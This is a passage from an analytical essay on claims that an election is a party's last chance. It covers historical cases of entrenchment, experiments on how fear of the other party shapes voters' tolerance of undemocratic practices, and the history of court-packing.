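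Anton gave the most testable version of his forecast in his rejoinder in the Claremont Review of Books, where he argued that eight years of Clinton would "permanently tip the national electoral map" through immigration and amnesty. Voegeli had said that Latinos might drift toward the Republicans, as Irish and Italian Americans had done. Anton replied that no such shift had ever happened, and that the party's best result with Latinos in a presidential election, 39 percent in 2004, had taken a wartime incumbent who spoke Spanish.

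Clinton lost, so the forecast was never directly tested, but the mechanism Anton described was. Immigration was very high under Joe Biden, and in 2024 Trump won the popular vote with between 43 and 48 percent of Latinos, depending on the survey. Voegeli was closer to right on this point, but he had also assumed that white college graduates would keep becoming more Republican, and over the next eight years they became more Democratic.

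Anton called 2016 "the final test". A review in the Claremont Review of Books describes his later book *The Stakes* as making the same plea for 2020. Morning Answer Chicago's *Flight 93 Election Author Michael Anton* (2026), an interview with him, described the republic in its headline as "Late or Already Dead". By then, Trump had won two of the three presidential elections held since the essay.

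### "The last election"

In 2024 Elon Musk, the owner of the social network X, made a similar forecast to a far larger audience. In March he wrote that if Democrats won the presidency and both houses of Congress, with enough senators to overcome a filibuster, they would give citizenship to all illegal immigrants and create a "permanent one-party deep socialist state", according to Axios' *Elon Musk's MAGA alliance* (2024). By 5 October he had dropped most of these conditions, telling a Trump rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, that "this will be the last election" if Trump lost, according to Fortune (2024).

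In a post of 29 September, reproduced by The Daily Wire, Musk calculated that if one in twenty illegal immigrants became a citizen each year, there would be about two million new voters in four years. He compared this with the margin in a swing state, which is often under 20,000. The total of two million assumes that there are ten million illegal immigrants. But recipients of asylum must first become permanent residents and can apply for citizenship only five years after that, as Fortune pointed out when Musk repeated the claim to the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. Anyone who became a permanent resident just after the 2024 election would therefore be too late to vote in the 2028 one. Mother Jones' *Let's Break Down All the Lies in Elon Musk's False Tweet* (2024) added that asylum seekers are not fast-tracked, contrary to what he said. His calculation also assumes that the new citizens would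 live in swing states and vote overwhelmingly for one party.

The March version is more plausible, because a Congress with large enough majorities could have shortened the wait for citizenship. Biden proposed a path to citizenship in 2021, but it would have taken most people eight years and it never passed. The Senate bill he was backing in February 2024 contained no broad path, according to Poynter (2024), which rated Musk's claim of a plan for a "permanent majority" false. Trump carried all seven swing states that November, at the end of the period in which Democrats had supposedly been filling them with voters.

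Democrats made last-chance claims in the same campaign. On 4 November 2024 Oprah Winfrey told a Harris rally in Philadelphia that if people did not turn out, they might lose the chance "to ever cast a ballot again". The Washington Examiner's *Oprah Winfrey warns not voting for Harris could mean never being able* noted that she did not elaborate. Marie Claire connected the warning to Trump's remark that if he won, people would not have to vote any more. Trump won, and in November 2025 Democrats won the governorships of Virginia and New Jersey.

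Later Democratic warnings rest on rules and institutions, and on things that Trump has done or said. He tried to overturn his defeat in 2020. Common Dreams' *It Would Be a 'Mistake' for Dems to Assume Trump Won't Try* (2026) reported that he told the New York Times around the start of 2026 that he regretted not ordering the military to seize voting machines in 2020. These are better evidence of intent than a population projection, but they are much weaker evidence that he would succeed than that he would try. Even Mother Jones' alarmed *Project 2026* (2025) accepted that he could not cancel the midterms on his own authority, because the states run them.

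California Governor Gavin Newsom has made both a strong and a weak version of the claim. In September 2025 he said on Stephen Colbert's television show that he feared there would be no election in 2028 "unless we wake up", according to CBS News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom tells Stephen Colbert*. In a separate clip, transcribed in PolitiQuote's *Gavin Newsom*, he said that there would be an election, but that "competitive authoritarians love elections". Political scientists use the term competitive authoritarianism for regimes that hold real contests on badly unequal terms. The weaker version is more plausible, but it is harder to refute because there is no agreed point at which an unequal contest stops being a real one.

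Newsom also used the forecast to justify Proposition 50, his plan to redraw California's congressional districts mid-decade. Arit John reported for CNN, in *Gavin Newsom explains more of his thinking on a 2028 run*, that he gave the risk to a "free and fair" election in 2028 as the reason for the plan. Dmitri Mehlhorn, a former Democratic strategist, went further. "Every check is gone," he said, according to Common Dreams, and he thought that Democratic states would have to consider threats of a federal-tax boycott and "a new understanding of the importance of gun ownership". His reasoning is close to Anton's, though from the opposite side, in that going outside the rules starts to look prudent if nothing within them can still work.

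Politicians in both parties have issued similar warnings ahead of the 2026 midterms. Trump has said that no Republican will ever again win the presidency without new voting laws, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Is Planning His 'Final Battle'*. The former Democratic House leader Dick Gephardt told the same outlet that the election was "for all the marbles". Senate Democrats set up a task force of at least 11 senators, whose staff listed roughly 100 possible threats, according to WPSU's *How Democrats in Congress are preparing for Trump midterm election interference* (2026).

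### Two cases in which the fear was right

Some parties have been shut out of power for a very long time. After federal troops stopped protecting Republican governments in the South in 1877, Southern Democrats kept Black voters from the polls by violence and fraud, and later by law. Mississippi's constitution of 1890 required voters to pay a poll tax and to read or explain a passage of the constitution, and other states copied it. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and 1,342 in 1904. Many poor whites lost the vote too. In Wilmington, North Carolina, armed white men overthrew an elected biracial city government in 1898.

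Republicans saw what was happening, and in 1890 the House passed a bill for federal supervision of congressional elections, but a filibuster killed it in the Senate early the next year. Mississippi did not have another Republican governor until 1992. Federal intervention did much to end the system, through the Supreme Court's 1944 decision against whites-only primaries and the Voting Rights Act of 1965, after years of protest by Black Southerners at great personal risk.

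Black people were a majority in Mississippi and South Carolina, and the white Democrats who built this system also told each other that free elections would mean permanent "Negro rule". They used this fear, sincere or not, to justify creating a permanent majority of their own.

The modern case is Hungary, where Viktor Orbán, then in opposition, told supporters in 2009 that one large party could stand at the center of politics for the next fifteen to twenty years. In April 2010 his party, Fidesz, won about 53 percent of the vote and two-thirds of the seats, enough to rewrite the constitution without other parties' votes. It added seats to the constitutional court and filled them. It forced out many senior judges by lowering their retirement age, and gave its own appointees long terms in charge of bodies such as the prosecution service. It also halved the size of parliament, redrew every district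 and abolished the second round of voting, which had let opposition parties combine behind one candidate. In 2014 Fidesz kept its two-thirds majority with about 45 percent of the vote. Businessmen close to the government bought much of the press, and in 2018 they gave hundreds of outlets to a single foundation.

Warnings in 2010 that Hungarians might not be able to remove Fidesz for a long time were right, but predictions that they never could were wrong. In April 2026 Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider who had broken with the party two years earlier, led his Tisza party to victory over Orbán, who conceded on election night. Tisza won a little over half the vote and more than two-thirds of the seats, because Orbán's election rules, which exaggerated the winner's lead, now benefited his opponent. That majority gave Magyar the votes to change the constitution and to deal with the officials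 Fidesz had left in place.

The case for striking first depends heavily on how long entrenchment lasts. Suppose the opponent in the toy model is still certain to entrench itself, but its entrenchment lasts four terms, as Orbán's did, and fair elections then return. Holding back is now worth about 4.5 terms in office instead of 1.8. If the party's own entrenchment would also last only four terms, a successful strike is worth about 6.7 terms instead of 10. Striking is then the better choice only if its chance of success is above about 61 percent, compared with 9 percent when exclusion is permanent. These numbers are invented, and the model still treats a failed strike as ruining a party forever.

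One election is not enough to conclude that entrenchment always wears off. Orbán governed inside the European Union, which withheld large sums from him, and his government counted the votes and accepted the result. In Venezuela in July 2024, the authorities declared Nicolás Maduro re-elected although the opposition had published tally sheets showing that he had lost heavily. Hungary's opposition lost under the new rules in 2014, 2018 and 2022, and it needed a rebel from inside the ruling party to win. Still, its supporters always had the vote, and most Black Southerners did not. This is probably the main reason Orbán's system lasted 16 years and the Southern one about three generations.

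### Testing a warning that may prevent what it predicts

Most last-chance claims predict what will happen if the speaker's side loses, so they cannot be tested when it wins. No one can know what a Clinton or a Harris administration would have done about immigration or the courts. Anton and Musk can therefore be judged only on their reasoning and their intermediate predictions, which were poor.

Warnings can also change the outcome. People who hear one may turn out to vote, sue, or prepare election officials for trouble. If the disaster then fails to arrive, the person who gave the warning can claim the credit, even if it was a false alarm. But a warning can also help bring about part of what it predicts. When Newsom justifies a new district map by warning of a rigged future, Republicans can cite the map as evidence that Democrats will rig elections when they can.

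The demographic forecasts are easier to judge because they predicted how particular groups would behave regardless of who won. As forecasts of permanent majorities they have failed every time, though the best of them never promised permanence. But these are a handful of cases from one country, in a period when its elections were mostly fair, so they provide little evidence about what happens when rules are changed or institutions are captured. In 1890, for example, a Mississippi Republican would have been badly mistaken to expect the regular turnover of earlier decades to continue.

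The steps between a lost election and permanent rule are easier to check than the final prediction. Fidesz passed its main laws openly within about two years, and Louisiana's rolls showed the collapse as it happened. Musk's story depended on millions of quick naturalizations, for which there was no legal route. The Senate Democrats' list can be checked in the same way after 3 November 2026 because it includes definite events, such as a declaration of a national election emergency and federal troops at polling places. If officials attempt some of these and courts stop them, the warning will have been justified even if the election goes smoothly. If nobody attempts any of them, the fear may have been exaggerated, or the preparations may have deterred someone, and telling which would require internal documents or testimony.

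## How fear of the other party changes voters

Voters could deter a first strike by reliably abandoning politicians who break the rules. Experiments suggest that American voters seldom do, and that fear of the other party is one reason, though researchers disagree about how much it matters.

### How little voters punish their own side

In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to choose between two invented candidates, like those in Svolik's work on polarization. Candidates who took a position that violated a democratic principle, such as fair elections or civil liberties, lost about 11.7 percent of the vote overall. The loss was only 3.5 percent in match-ups with the combinations of party and policy that real elections usually offer. About 13.1 percent of respondents were willing to vote for the other party when their own party's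 candidate violated a democratic principle.

Ignorance does not seem to explain why voters tolerate undemocratic candidates. When asked directly, the vast majority of respondents could tell undemocratic practices from democratic ones, yet they punished candidates more for underpaying taxes or having an affair than for taking an undemocratic position. Republicans and Democrats were about equally prone to forgiving in their own party what they punished in the other.

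A real election gave some support to these results. The day before Montana's 2017 special election for the US House, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Absentee voters had already cast their ballots, so Graham and Svolik could compare their votes with those cast on election day in the same precincts. Only moderate precincts turned against Gianforte, and he won. An assault on one reporter is a weak stand-in for an attack on democracy, but the result shows real voters overlooking conduct that few would defend.

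Graham and Svolik explain the pattern with a simple formula. Suppose that voters care about a single policy issue, on which voter i's ideal position is x_i and candidate j's platform is x_j. The voter's payoff from that candidate is

−α(x_i − x_j)² − δM_j

where α is the weight the voter gives to the issue, M_j is how undemocratic the candidate's position is, and δ is the weight the voter gives to fair competition. If neither candidate is undemocratic, everyone picks the nearer one, and the dividing line between their supporters runs midway between the two platforms. If one candidate has an M of 1 and the other has an M of 0, the line moves toward the offender by δ divided by 2α times the distance between the platforms. The offender loses the voters whom the line passes.

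For example, suppose voters are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 10, with α = 1 and δ = 4. With platforms at 4 and 6, the line between the two parties' voters moves from 5 to 6, and the offender loses a tenth of the electorate. With platforms at 2 and 8, the line moves by only a third of a point, and the offender loses about 3 percent. Voters value democracy equally in both cases, but when the parties are far apart, they have to give up more on policy to act on that value.

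The experiment told respondents where both candidates stood, but voters in a real election have to guess what the other party would do in power. Their guess matters because, in the formula, the line moves in proportion to the difference between the two candidates' values of M. Voters who think the other party would break the same rules see no difference, so they have no reason to desert their candidate. If they think the other party would do worse, the line moves in the offender's favor, and it moves further the more they value democracy. Voters who are wrong about their opponents can therefore support an attack on democratic rules because they care about democracy.

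### The subversion dilemma

Voters on both sides may want to keep democracy, but if they come to believe that the other side is about to subvert it, they may accept their own leaders subverting it first. In *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, Braley, Lenz, Adjodah and colleagues (2023) tested whether this happens. They call the situation a subversion dilemma, after the security dilemma in international relations, in which a state that arms only to defend itself frightens its neighbors into arming too, and perhaps into attacking first.

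A companion essay of the same title compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, which is not quite right. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so reassurance about the other side does not change its choice. The situation it describes is closer to what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each side prefers to keep the rules as long as the other does, so reassurance can work.

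A survey described in *False assumptions about election malfeasance could create a 'death spiral' for democracy* (Dizikes, 2023) asked 1,973 Americans about seven undemocratic actions, such as limiting polling stations or banning rallies. Respondents said whether they would support each action and estimated whether their opponents would. On average, Democrats said they would support 1.5 of the seven actions and expected Republicans to support 5.0. Republicans said they would support 1.2 and expected Democrats to support 5.2.

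Pasek, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues had already found a similar gap with a different measure in *Misperceptions about out-partisans’ democratic values may erode democracy* (2022). They surveyed 2,200 Americans in two studies and found that members of both parties valued democratic features such as free and fair elections but thought the other party valued them far less. Democrats estimated that the average Democrat valued these features 56 percent more than the average Republican in one study and 77 percent more in the other. Republicans put their own party's lead at 82 and 88 percent.

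In Braley and colleagues' survey, people who expected more subversion from their opponents were more willing to accept it from their own side. This held after controlling for strength of party loyalty, extreme policy views, ethnic antagonism and dislike of the other party. But the causation could run the other way, because someone who already wants to break the rules has a motive to believe that everyone does.

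Two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 participants, changed what people believed about the other party's commitment to democracy. Participants answered seven questions on the subject. After each answer, the treatment group learned what members of that party had told the researchers, while the control group received no feedback. In the first experiment, the control group rated its opponents' willingness to subvert democratic norms at 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the treatment group rated it at 0.40. The treatment group also became less willing to break norms themselves and less willing to vote for hypothetical candidates who broke them, and they reported warmer feelings toward the other party. The second experiment changed the format to make later questions harder to anticipate, and its results were broadly similar.

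The 2022 draft, *The Subversion Dilemma*, said only that partisans "may" become more willing to vote against norm-breakers in their own party, which is the effect that would do most to deter politicians. The published article dropped the "may." Even with that qualification, the experiments are good evidence that beliefs about opponents affect how people judge their own side, at least in the few minutes after the beliefs change.

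### Repeating the experiment

Freitag, Kiemes and Wuttke (2025), in *Replication of "Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding"*, repeated the experiment in Germany with few changes, though they had to decide what counted as the opposing party in a country with several. Correcting people's beliefs lowered their own willingness to subvert democratic norms from 0.25 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. They report that this difference, 0.4 standard deviations, is 8 percent larger than the original effect, which implies an American figure of about 0.37. Both effects are moderate, and it is encouraging that a separate team found almost the same result in a different party system.

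In his doctoral dissertation at the University of Ottawa, *Citizen Support for Democracy and Undemocratic Practices* (2025), Bordeleau found less support for the theory. He tested it in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, which he describes as moderately polarized multiparty systems, and used a broader list of undemocratic practices. He found that mistaken beliefs about opponents did not explain much of the support for subversion in any of the three countries, and that the results varied by type of practice.

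Both findings could be true, because changing a belief can shift an attitude even if the belief accounts for little of the difference among citizens. Bordeleau's other chapters suggest some other influences. He finds that young people are much more tolerant of undemocratic practices, and that citizens in general give up checks on the government more readily than elections or political rights. The number of parties cannot by itself explain why his result differs from the German one, since Germany also has a multiparty system. The level of polarization or the choice of practices might explain it. If the effect depends on the practices chosen, the seven in the original survey may have been ones likely to show it.

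Other corrections have also had mixed results. *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025) reviews several experiments that reduced support for undemocratic practices or political violence, and others that had no effect on support for undemocratic practices or only reduced dislike of the other party.

The largest comparison is *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024). It tested 25 of the 252 ideas submitted by researchers and activists on 32,059 Americans, against a common control group. A version of Braley and colleagues' correction reduced support for undemocratic practices by 5.76 points on a 100-point scale, more than any other treatment. The control group averaged 26.5, so the correction removed about a fifth of the support, much as in Germany.

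Most of the improvement had faded two weeks later. When the team surveyed 8,644 participants again, only one of the ten effects it retested on support for undemocratic practices and political violence had lasted. Among treatments that had worked at first, the average effect on support for undemocratic practices had shrunk to 7 percent of its original size, while the effect on willingness to vote for undemocratic candidates was still at 42 percent. Voelkel and colleagues had not expected one short online exposure to have a large and lasting effect, and they suggest that lasting change would need repetition, for instance through what party leaders say or what social media feeds promote. That seems likely, though people spreading fear of the other party could use repetition too.

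The megastudy also gives reason to doubt the correction. Its control group scored 26.5 on support for undemocratic practices but 52.5 on willingness to vote for candidates of their own party who engaged in them. Respondents may also understate their own willingness to break rules, because disapproving in a survey has no consequences. The finding that most Republicans reject undemocratic practices is therefore accurate about what Republicans tell researchers but too optimistic about how they would vote, and the same applies to Democrats. The misperception is probably real, since polite answers alone cannot explain a gap of more than three norms out of seven, but the true gap is likely to be smaller than the surveys suggest.

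Making people like the other party is different from correcting their fears about it. Of the 25 treatments, 23 reduced dislike of the other party, but only six reduced support for undemocratic practices. Experts whom the team surveyed had expected a correlation of about 0.5 between the two effects, but it was 0.25. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports a June 2026 experiment in which conversations with an AI exposed people to disagreement from their own side or agreement from the other. Neither kind of conversation meaningfully changed their willingness to justify violence or undemocratic acts for their party. Most participants already rejected such acts, which left little room for improvement.

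### What warnings do

One treatment in the megastudy was fairly similar to the public warnings about the end of democracy. Participants watched a video of unrest and police repression in countries where democracy had partly or wholly collapsed, such as Venezuela, Russia and Turkey. The video ended with scenes from the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and a warning against complacency. Participants then answered questions about how they could protect democracy.

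| Treatment | Support for undemocratic practices | Support for partisan violence |
|---|---|---|
| Survey data on the other party's commitment to democracy | −5.76 | −1.62 |
| Video on democratic collapse | −4.74 | +2.29 |
| Video of partisans learning that they had misjudged the other side | −2.24 | −2.79 |
| Joint advertisement by rival candidates for governor | −2.17 | −2.00 |

The changes are in points on 100-point scales, measured against the control group, which averaged 26.5 for undemocratic practices and 10.8 for violence.

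The warning reduced support for undemocratic practices nearly as much as the best treatment did. It also reduced denial of recent presidential election results and support for undemocratic candidates, and it increased support for reforms such as automatic voter registration. But it was the only one of the 25 treatments that increased support for partisan violence, and the increase came mainly from the most conservative Republicans. Voelkel and colleagues suggest that these Republicans may have objected to the footage of 6 January, because many Republicans regard that day's events as a legitimate protest. If so, a warning can backfire when people take it as an accusation against their own side.

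That explanation is a guess made after the fact. The video told viewers that democracies can collapse and that citizens should guard against it, whereas the last-chance rhetoric of Michael Anton, Elon Musk and Gavin Newsom named the party that would do the damage. That rhetoric is closer to the belief that Braley and colleagues' correction was meant to weaken, so the megastudy gives no reason to expect it to have the same benefit.

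Another treatment tried to calm fears of defeat by telling participants that their own party dominated American politics and would continue to for the foreseeable future. It did not reduce dislike of the other party, and it increased support for undemocratic practices. Four treatments increased this support, but the political groups responsible differed between treatments, so a single theory is unlikely to explain them all. Still, the result fits the idea that parties accept limits on power because they may lose later, and that people who expect to stay in power have less use for those limits.

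*It's Not Just Trump*, a study of Americans' support for norm violations over several presidencies, also found that members of both parties supported violations of liberal democratic norms more when their own party held the White House. The gap between the parties widened during both Barack Obama's presidency and Donald Trump's first, and it was already fairly wide in George W. Bush's second term. One possible cause is frustration with a Congress that blocks the president. Another is that people gradually forget what it was like to live under a president they opposed, and so forget why they wanted checks on presidential power.

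Fear of the other party takes two forms. People who worry that their opponents will cheat become more willing to cheat first, and evidence that the opponents would play fair makes them less willing. The ordinary worry that opponents may win the next election can do some good, because it gives people a reason to keep the rules that would protect them in defeat. A message that promises victory may do harm if it removes only this second worry.

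Politicians can also reassure voters themselves. In October 2020, Spencer Cox and Chris Peterson, the Republican and Democratic candidates for governor of Utah, promised in a joint advertisement to accept the result of their election. Participants in the megastudy saw it up to four years later, and most lived in other states, but it still reduced their support for undemocratic practices and violence. The effects were small, but a joint advertisement costs little and is hard to dismiss as propaganda for either party.

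### When politicians claim to be defending democracy

Braley and colleagues infer that aspiring autocrats may erode democracy by accusing their opponents of subverting it. Gabriel Lenz, one of the team, argues that Trump's supporters see him as leveling a playing field they think was already tilted against them. But the team's experiments only reduced people's fears and did not test whether a politician's accusation would raise them.

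In *Subverting democracy in the name of democracy*, Bor and Mazepus (2026) studied 5,008 people in the United States and Poland. Between 1 and 5 November 2024, just before the presidential election, 3,008 Americans read a mock news article about a new election law passed by a state legislature. The law let the secretary of state appoint special commissioners in any county with suspected fraud and order a new election if wrongdoing was found. The researchers randomly varied which party had passed the law and how its spokesperson responded. The spokesperson cited the party's mandate from the voters, cited the need to stop election fraud by the other party, or declined to comment. Every version also quoted criticism from the opposing party and a nonpartisan group.

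Neither defense measurably changed support for the law. On a scale from 0 to 1, blaming the other party raised support by 0.01 and citing the mandate raised it by 0.004, both well within the margin of error. Support rose by 0.10 when the reader's own party passed the law. Only 56 percent of readers could say afterwards which party had passed the law, and only 59 percent could say what reason it gave. Among those who had paid attention, the justifications raised support by about 0.05 and having their own party pass the law raised it by 0.27, though Bor and Mazepus warn that comparisons within this group are less reliable.

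In the second experiment, 2,000 Poles read an article about a plan to take over public broadcasting, and those who failed a short test on the details had to read it again. The researchers wanted to measure the largest effect a justification could have. Justifying the plan by blaming the other party raised support by 0.04 on average, and by 0.08 when the respondent's favorite party was behind the plan. Justifications from the respondent's least-liked party had no effect. Support was 0.20 higher when the respondent's favorite party was behind the plan.

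These results are evidence against the idea that a politician can persuade voters to accept subversion by accusing the other side, at least in a single news story that includes a rebuttal. They are more consistent with the claim that fear matters. Most partisans in Braley and colleagues' survey already thought their opponents would break most of the rules, so one more accusation gave them no new information, whereas the survey data surprised them. Years of accusations could have built up that belief, but a short experiment can't measure their effect.

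Clayton (2022), in *The Public's Response to Democratic Backsliding*, found that such rhetoric had more effect. In experiments based on real proposals to change American election law, she compared open seizures of power with what she calls groundwork, legal changes that make a later seizure possible. Respondents saw groundwork as much less threatening. When their own party's politicians defended it as good for democracy, they saw even less of a threat, and comfortable majorities of partisans supported it. The effect of such rhetoric may depend heavily on whether voters also hear criticism of it. This could explain some of the difference between her findings and those of Bor and Mazepus, who cite earlier work in which politicians' explanations failed once other speakers questioned their motives.

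Clayton's distinction matters for constitutional hardball, which is nearly always groundwork. A law that gives a party official control of vote counting can be read in several ways, and a voter who would never approve of overturning an election may see nothing wrong with the law.

### Whether partisans see the violation at all

The political scientist Suthan Krishnarajan offers a different account of why voters tolerate rule-breaking by their own party. As Clayton summarizes it, partisans fail to recognize an act as undemocratic when they stand to gain from it politically, so they do not weigh the damage against the policy they want. *Perceived Democraticness of Parties From Citizens’ Perspectives*, a study of Canadian voters, starts from a similar idea, expecting people to think less of another party after it behaves undemocratically but not to change their view of their own party.

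Graham and Svolik's respondents could identify undemocratic practices on a list, but it is harder for voters to recognize such a practice when their own party has just adopted it for reasons that sound good. Voters may also disagree about what democracy requires, as *The demand side of democratic backsliding* argues. The paper notes that studies of whether partisan loyalty makes voters more tolerant of violations have had mixed results, with some finding no effect.

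These explanations call for different responses. If voters knowingly accept less democracy to get the policies they want, lowering the stakes of each election would help. If they act out of fear, they need evidence that the other side will follow the rules. Neither response would do much for voters who think their party has done nothing wrong. They would have to hear otherwise from someone on their own side.

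Braley and colleagues' experiments are evidence against a pure version of Krishnarajan's account. The correction contained no information about people's own party or about whether any practice was undemocratic, yet it changed which practices they would accept. Fear could still work partly through perception, since people who believe the other side is stealing elections may sincerely see a harsh voting law as a defense of democracy. None of the experiments cleanly separates the two explanations, and Bordeleau's results suggest that their relative importance differs between countries. According to Bor and Mazepus, Elisabeth Gidengil and colleagues compared several motives in the United States and Canada and found that the most common was wanting one's own side's program enacted. Fear is probably one reason many voters accept undemocratic practices, but the main reason for only a few.

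### From voters to politicians

Braley and colleagues report that Democrats sometimes object to the whole idea of reassuring Republicans because they think Republicans are the ones breaking the rules. One participant complained to the research ethics board that the study was spreading Republican propaganda. The complaint was unfair, because the researchers' description of ordinary Republicans matched their data. Still, the reassurance has a limit, because a Democrat who learns that most Republican voters value fair elections has learned very little about whether Republican officials will certify the next one, and officials are the people who can entrench a party.

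*Uncommon and nonpartisan*, a 2024 study of American attitudes, found that people in both parties overwhelmingly endorse democratic norms and reject political violence. The main exception was that Republicans strongly supported putting party loyalty above the Constitution in contested elections, and that support grew during the survey. The study concludes that politicians can erode democracy without public support for it. As an example, Voelkel and colleagues note that Republican voters in 2022 nominated nearly 300 candidates who had denied or questioned the 2020 presidential election result, and more than 170 of them won.

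Politicians might respond to the same correction as voters. James Druckman and colleagues reported in 2023 that correcting American state legislators' beliefs about the other party reduced their stated support for undemocratic practices. This is the most direct evidence that fear affects people who hold power, but legislators give up nothing by answering a survey. When they vote on a district map or an election law, they have to consider their seats, careers and party leaders. Voters may be in an assurance game, where each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to show it. Their representatives may be in something closer to a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains from hardball whatever the other does, because the representatives get to keep the office.

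Voters' attitudes can still restrain politicians who expect a violation to lose them votes. A loss of 3.5 percent may change the winner of a close race, but it doesn't threaten a candidate in a safe seat. Graham and Svolik conclude that where one party has a large enough advantage, its officials may face no effective penalty from voters.

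## Court-packing, the filibuster and new states

Voters can threaten to remove a legislator who holds a marginal seat, but not a federal judge, who serves for life. A party that expects to lose elections therefore has a reason to fill the courts before it leaves office. The party that replaces it then has a reason to add seats to regain control of them.

### Majorities that outlast elections

A majority in Congress can disappear in one election, but a majority on the Supreme Court changes only when justices die or retire, and they now stay much longer than they used to. Sen (2021) reported in *Written Testimony* for President Joe Biden's commission on the Court that justices appointed between 1937 and 1950 served 15.7 years on average, while those appointed since 1990 who had already left served 26.3. Some justices also seem to time their retirements to fall under a president of their own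 party, though the evidence is modest, as 59 percent of those who retired after 1937 did so. In 50 of the 84 years from 1937 to 2020, at least six of the nine justices had been appointed by presidents of the same party.

In 2023 a team that includes Sen estimated that, if the Court stayed the same size, Democratic appointees would probably not have a majority again until 2065. According to Balls & Strikes (2023), a progressive site about the courts, the date would have been 2029 if the Senate had confirmed Merrick Garland. On that estimate, the 2016 blockade delayed a Democratic-appointed majority by 36 years. Neither date deserves much confidence, because both depend on assumptions about who wins future elections and predate Donald Trump's victory in 2024. Still, a Democrat who sees these estimates might think that winning elections is no longer enough.

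The law professor Neil Siegel describes a preemptive argument that Democrats should add seats to the Supreme Court while they can, because if Republicans under Trump are about to end American democracy, Democrats will soon be unable to change the Court by winning elections. In *The Trouble with Court-Packing* (2022), Siegel rejects packing in all but "three genuinely extreme circumstances". His opponents could reply that by the time everyone agrees the circumstances are extreme, it will be too late to act.

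### 1801, 1937 and Poland in 2015

The Federalists lost the presidency and both houses of Congress in the elections of 1800, and Thomas Jefferson's Democratic-Republicans were due to take over in March 1801. On 13 February the outgoing president, John Adams, signed a law that created sixteen circuit judgeships and ended the Supreme Court justices' duty to sit on circuit courts, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Landmark Legislation*. The law also cut the Supreme Court from six seats to five, starting at the next vacancy. Levy (1986), in *Judiciary Act of 1801*, says the purpose of the cut was to stop Jefferson from making an appointment. Adams quickly gave the new judgeships to Federalists, whom the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center's *Judiciary Act of 1801* calls the "midnight judges".

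The new majority repealed the law in 1802 and abolished the judgeships. According to the Federal Judicial Center's summary of the debate, Federalists objected that the Constitution protects judges' tenure and pay, and their opponents answered that the power to create lower courts implies the power to abolish them. The Supreme Court let the repeal stand in 1803. No justice had left while the law was in force, so the Court never shrank to five.

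The Federalists were right to fear a lasting defeat, since they never again won the presidency or either house, but the sixteen judgeships did nothing for them. They gained far more from an ordinary appointment in January 1801, when Adams filled a vacancy by making John Marshall chief justice. Marshall led the Court until 1835, long after his party had collapsed.

Franklin Roosevelt proposed his court-packing plan in 1937, when his party was at the height of its power. He had carried 46 of the 48 states the year before, but the Court kept striking down parts of his New Deal, and no justice had left in his first term. He asked Congress to let him appoint an extra justice for each one over 70 who did not retire, up to six. He first presented this as help for overworked elderly justices, which convinced almost nobody. Democrats held more than three-quarters of the Senate, yet the Judiciary Committee,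 which they controlled, condemned the plan as a "needless, futile, and utterly dangerous abandonment of constitutional principle", in a report that the lawyer Gene Schaerr quotes in his testimony to the House. In July the Senate sent the bill back to committee, where it died.

By then the Court had begun to uphold New Deal laws, and a conservative justice had announced his retirement. Many people have credited Roosevelt's threat with the Court's shift, although the justices had voted privately on the first important case before he revealed his plan. By the summer of 1941 he had appointed seven of the nine justices through ordinary vacancies. His fear that the Court would obstruct him indefinitely was therefore wrong, at least as long as his party could keep winning presidential elections.

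In Poland both parties moved early. The Sejm, the lower house of parliament, elects the Constitutional Tribunal's fifteen judges for nine-year terms, five of which were due to end late in 2015. The governing party, Civic Platform, expected to lose the October election to Law and Justice, a nationalist conservative party whose leader, Jarosław Kaczyński, had promised in 2011 that there would one day be a "Budapest in Warsaw". In June the Sejm passed a law that let it choose successors for all five judges, and on 8 October it elected them. Three of the seats fell vacant on 6 November, while the old Sejm was still in office. The other two fell vacant in December, so it was up to the new Sejm to fill them.

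Law and Justice won an outright majority. According to a chronology by the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights (2022), a Polish rights group, President Andrzej Duda, who came from the same party, refused to swear in any of the five judges. The new Sejm declared the judges' October elections void and on 2 December elected five judges of its own. Duda swore in four of them overnight. Hours later the Tribunal ruled that the old Sejm had the right to fill three of the seats but not the other two.

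The Venice Commission, a panel of constitutional lawyers who advise the Council of Europe, concluded in March 2016 that both majorities had acted unconstitutionally, according to the Council of Europe's *Poland should settle its constitutional crisis* (2016). The breaches were unequal, because Civic Platform had overreached by two seats while Law and Justice had taken three that were lawfully filled. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation regarding the Rule of Law in Poland* called for the October judges to take up those three seats. The new majority also imposed a high attendance quorum and a two-thirds voting requirement, which threatened to cripple the Tribunal and were not needed to correct a two-seat overreach.

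Law and Justice might have captured the Tribunal anyway. Kaczyński's admiration for Viktor Orbán suggests that he didn't need provoking, in which case Civic Platform's fear was justified. But Civic Platform gained nothing by trying to appoint judges first, because none of the five October judges ever took a seat. The attempt also let the new government answer every protest by saying that Civic Platform had started it, which was true as far as the two December seats were concerned. By the end of 2016, judges chosen by Law and Justice ran the Tribunal. After the party lost power in 2023, the next government refused to publish the Tribunal's judgments, so the country's highest constitutional court had little authority with half of its politicians.

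### A century of retaliation, simulated

Critics of packing often warn that the parties would keep adding seats until the Court was absurdly large. In *The Endgame of Court-Packing*, Adam Chilton, Daniel Epps, Kyle Rozema and Maya Sen tested this by simulating the next hundred years. In the 2021 version, as Sen described it in her testimony, Democrats begin by adding four seats, which turns a 6–3 Republican majority into a 7–6 Democratic one. After that, a president's party can add seats only if it also controls the Senate and has appointed a minority of the justices. It does so half of the time, adding just enough seats for a bare majority. The team based party control, life expectancy and retirement on historical data.

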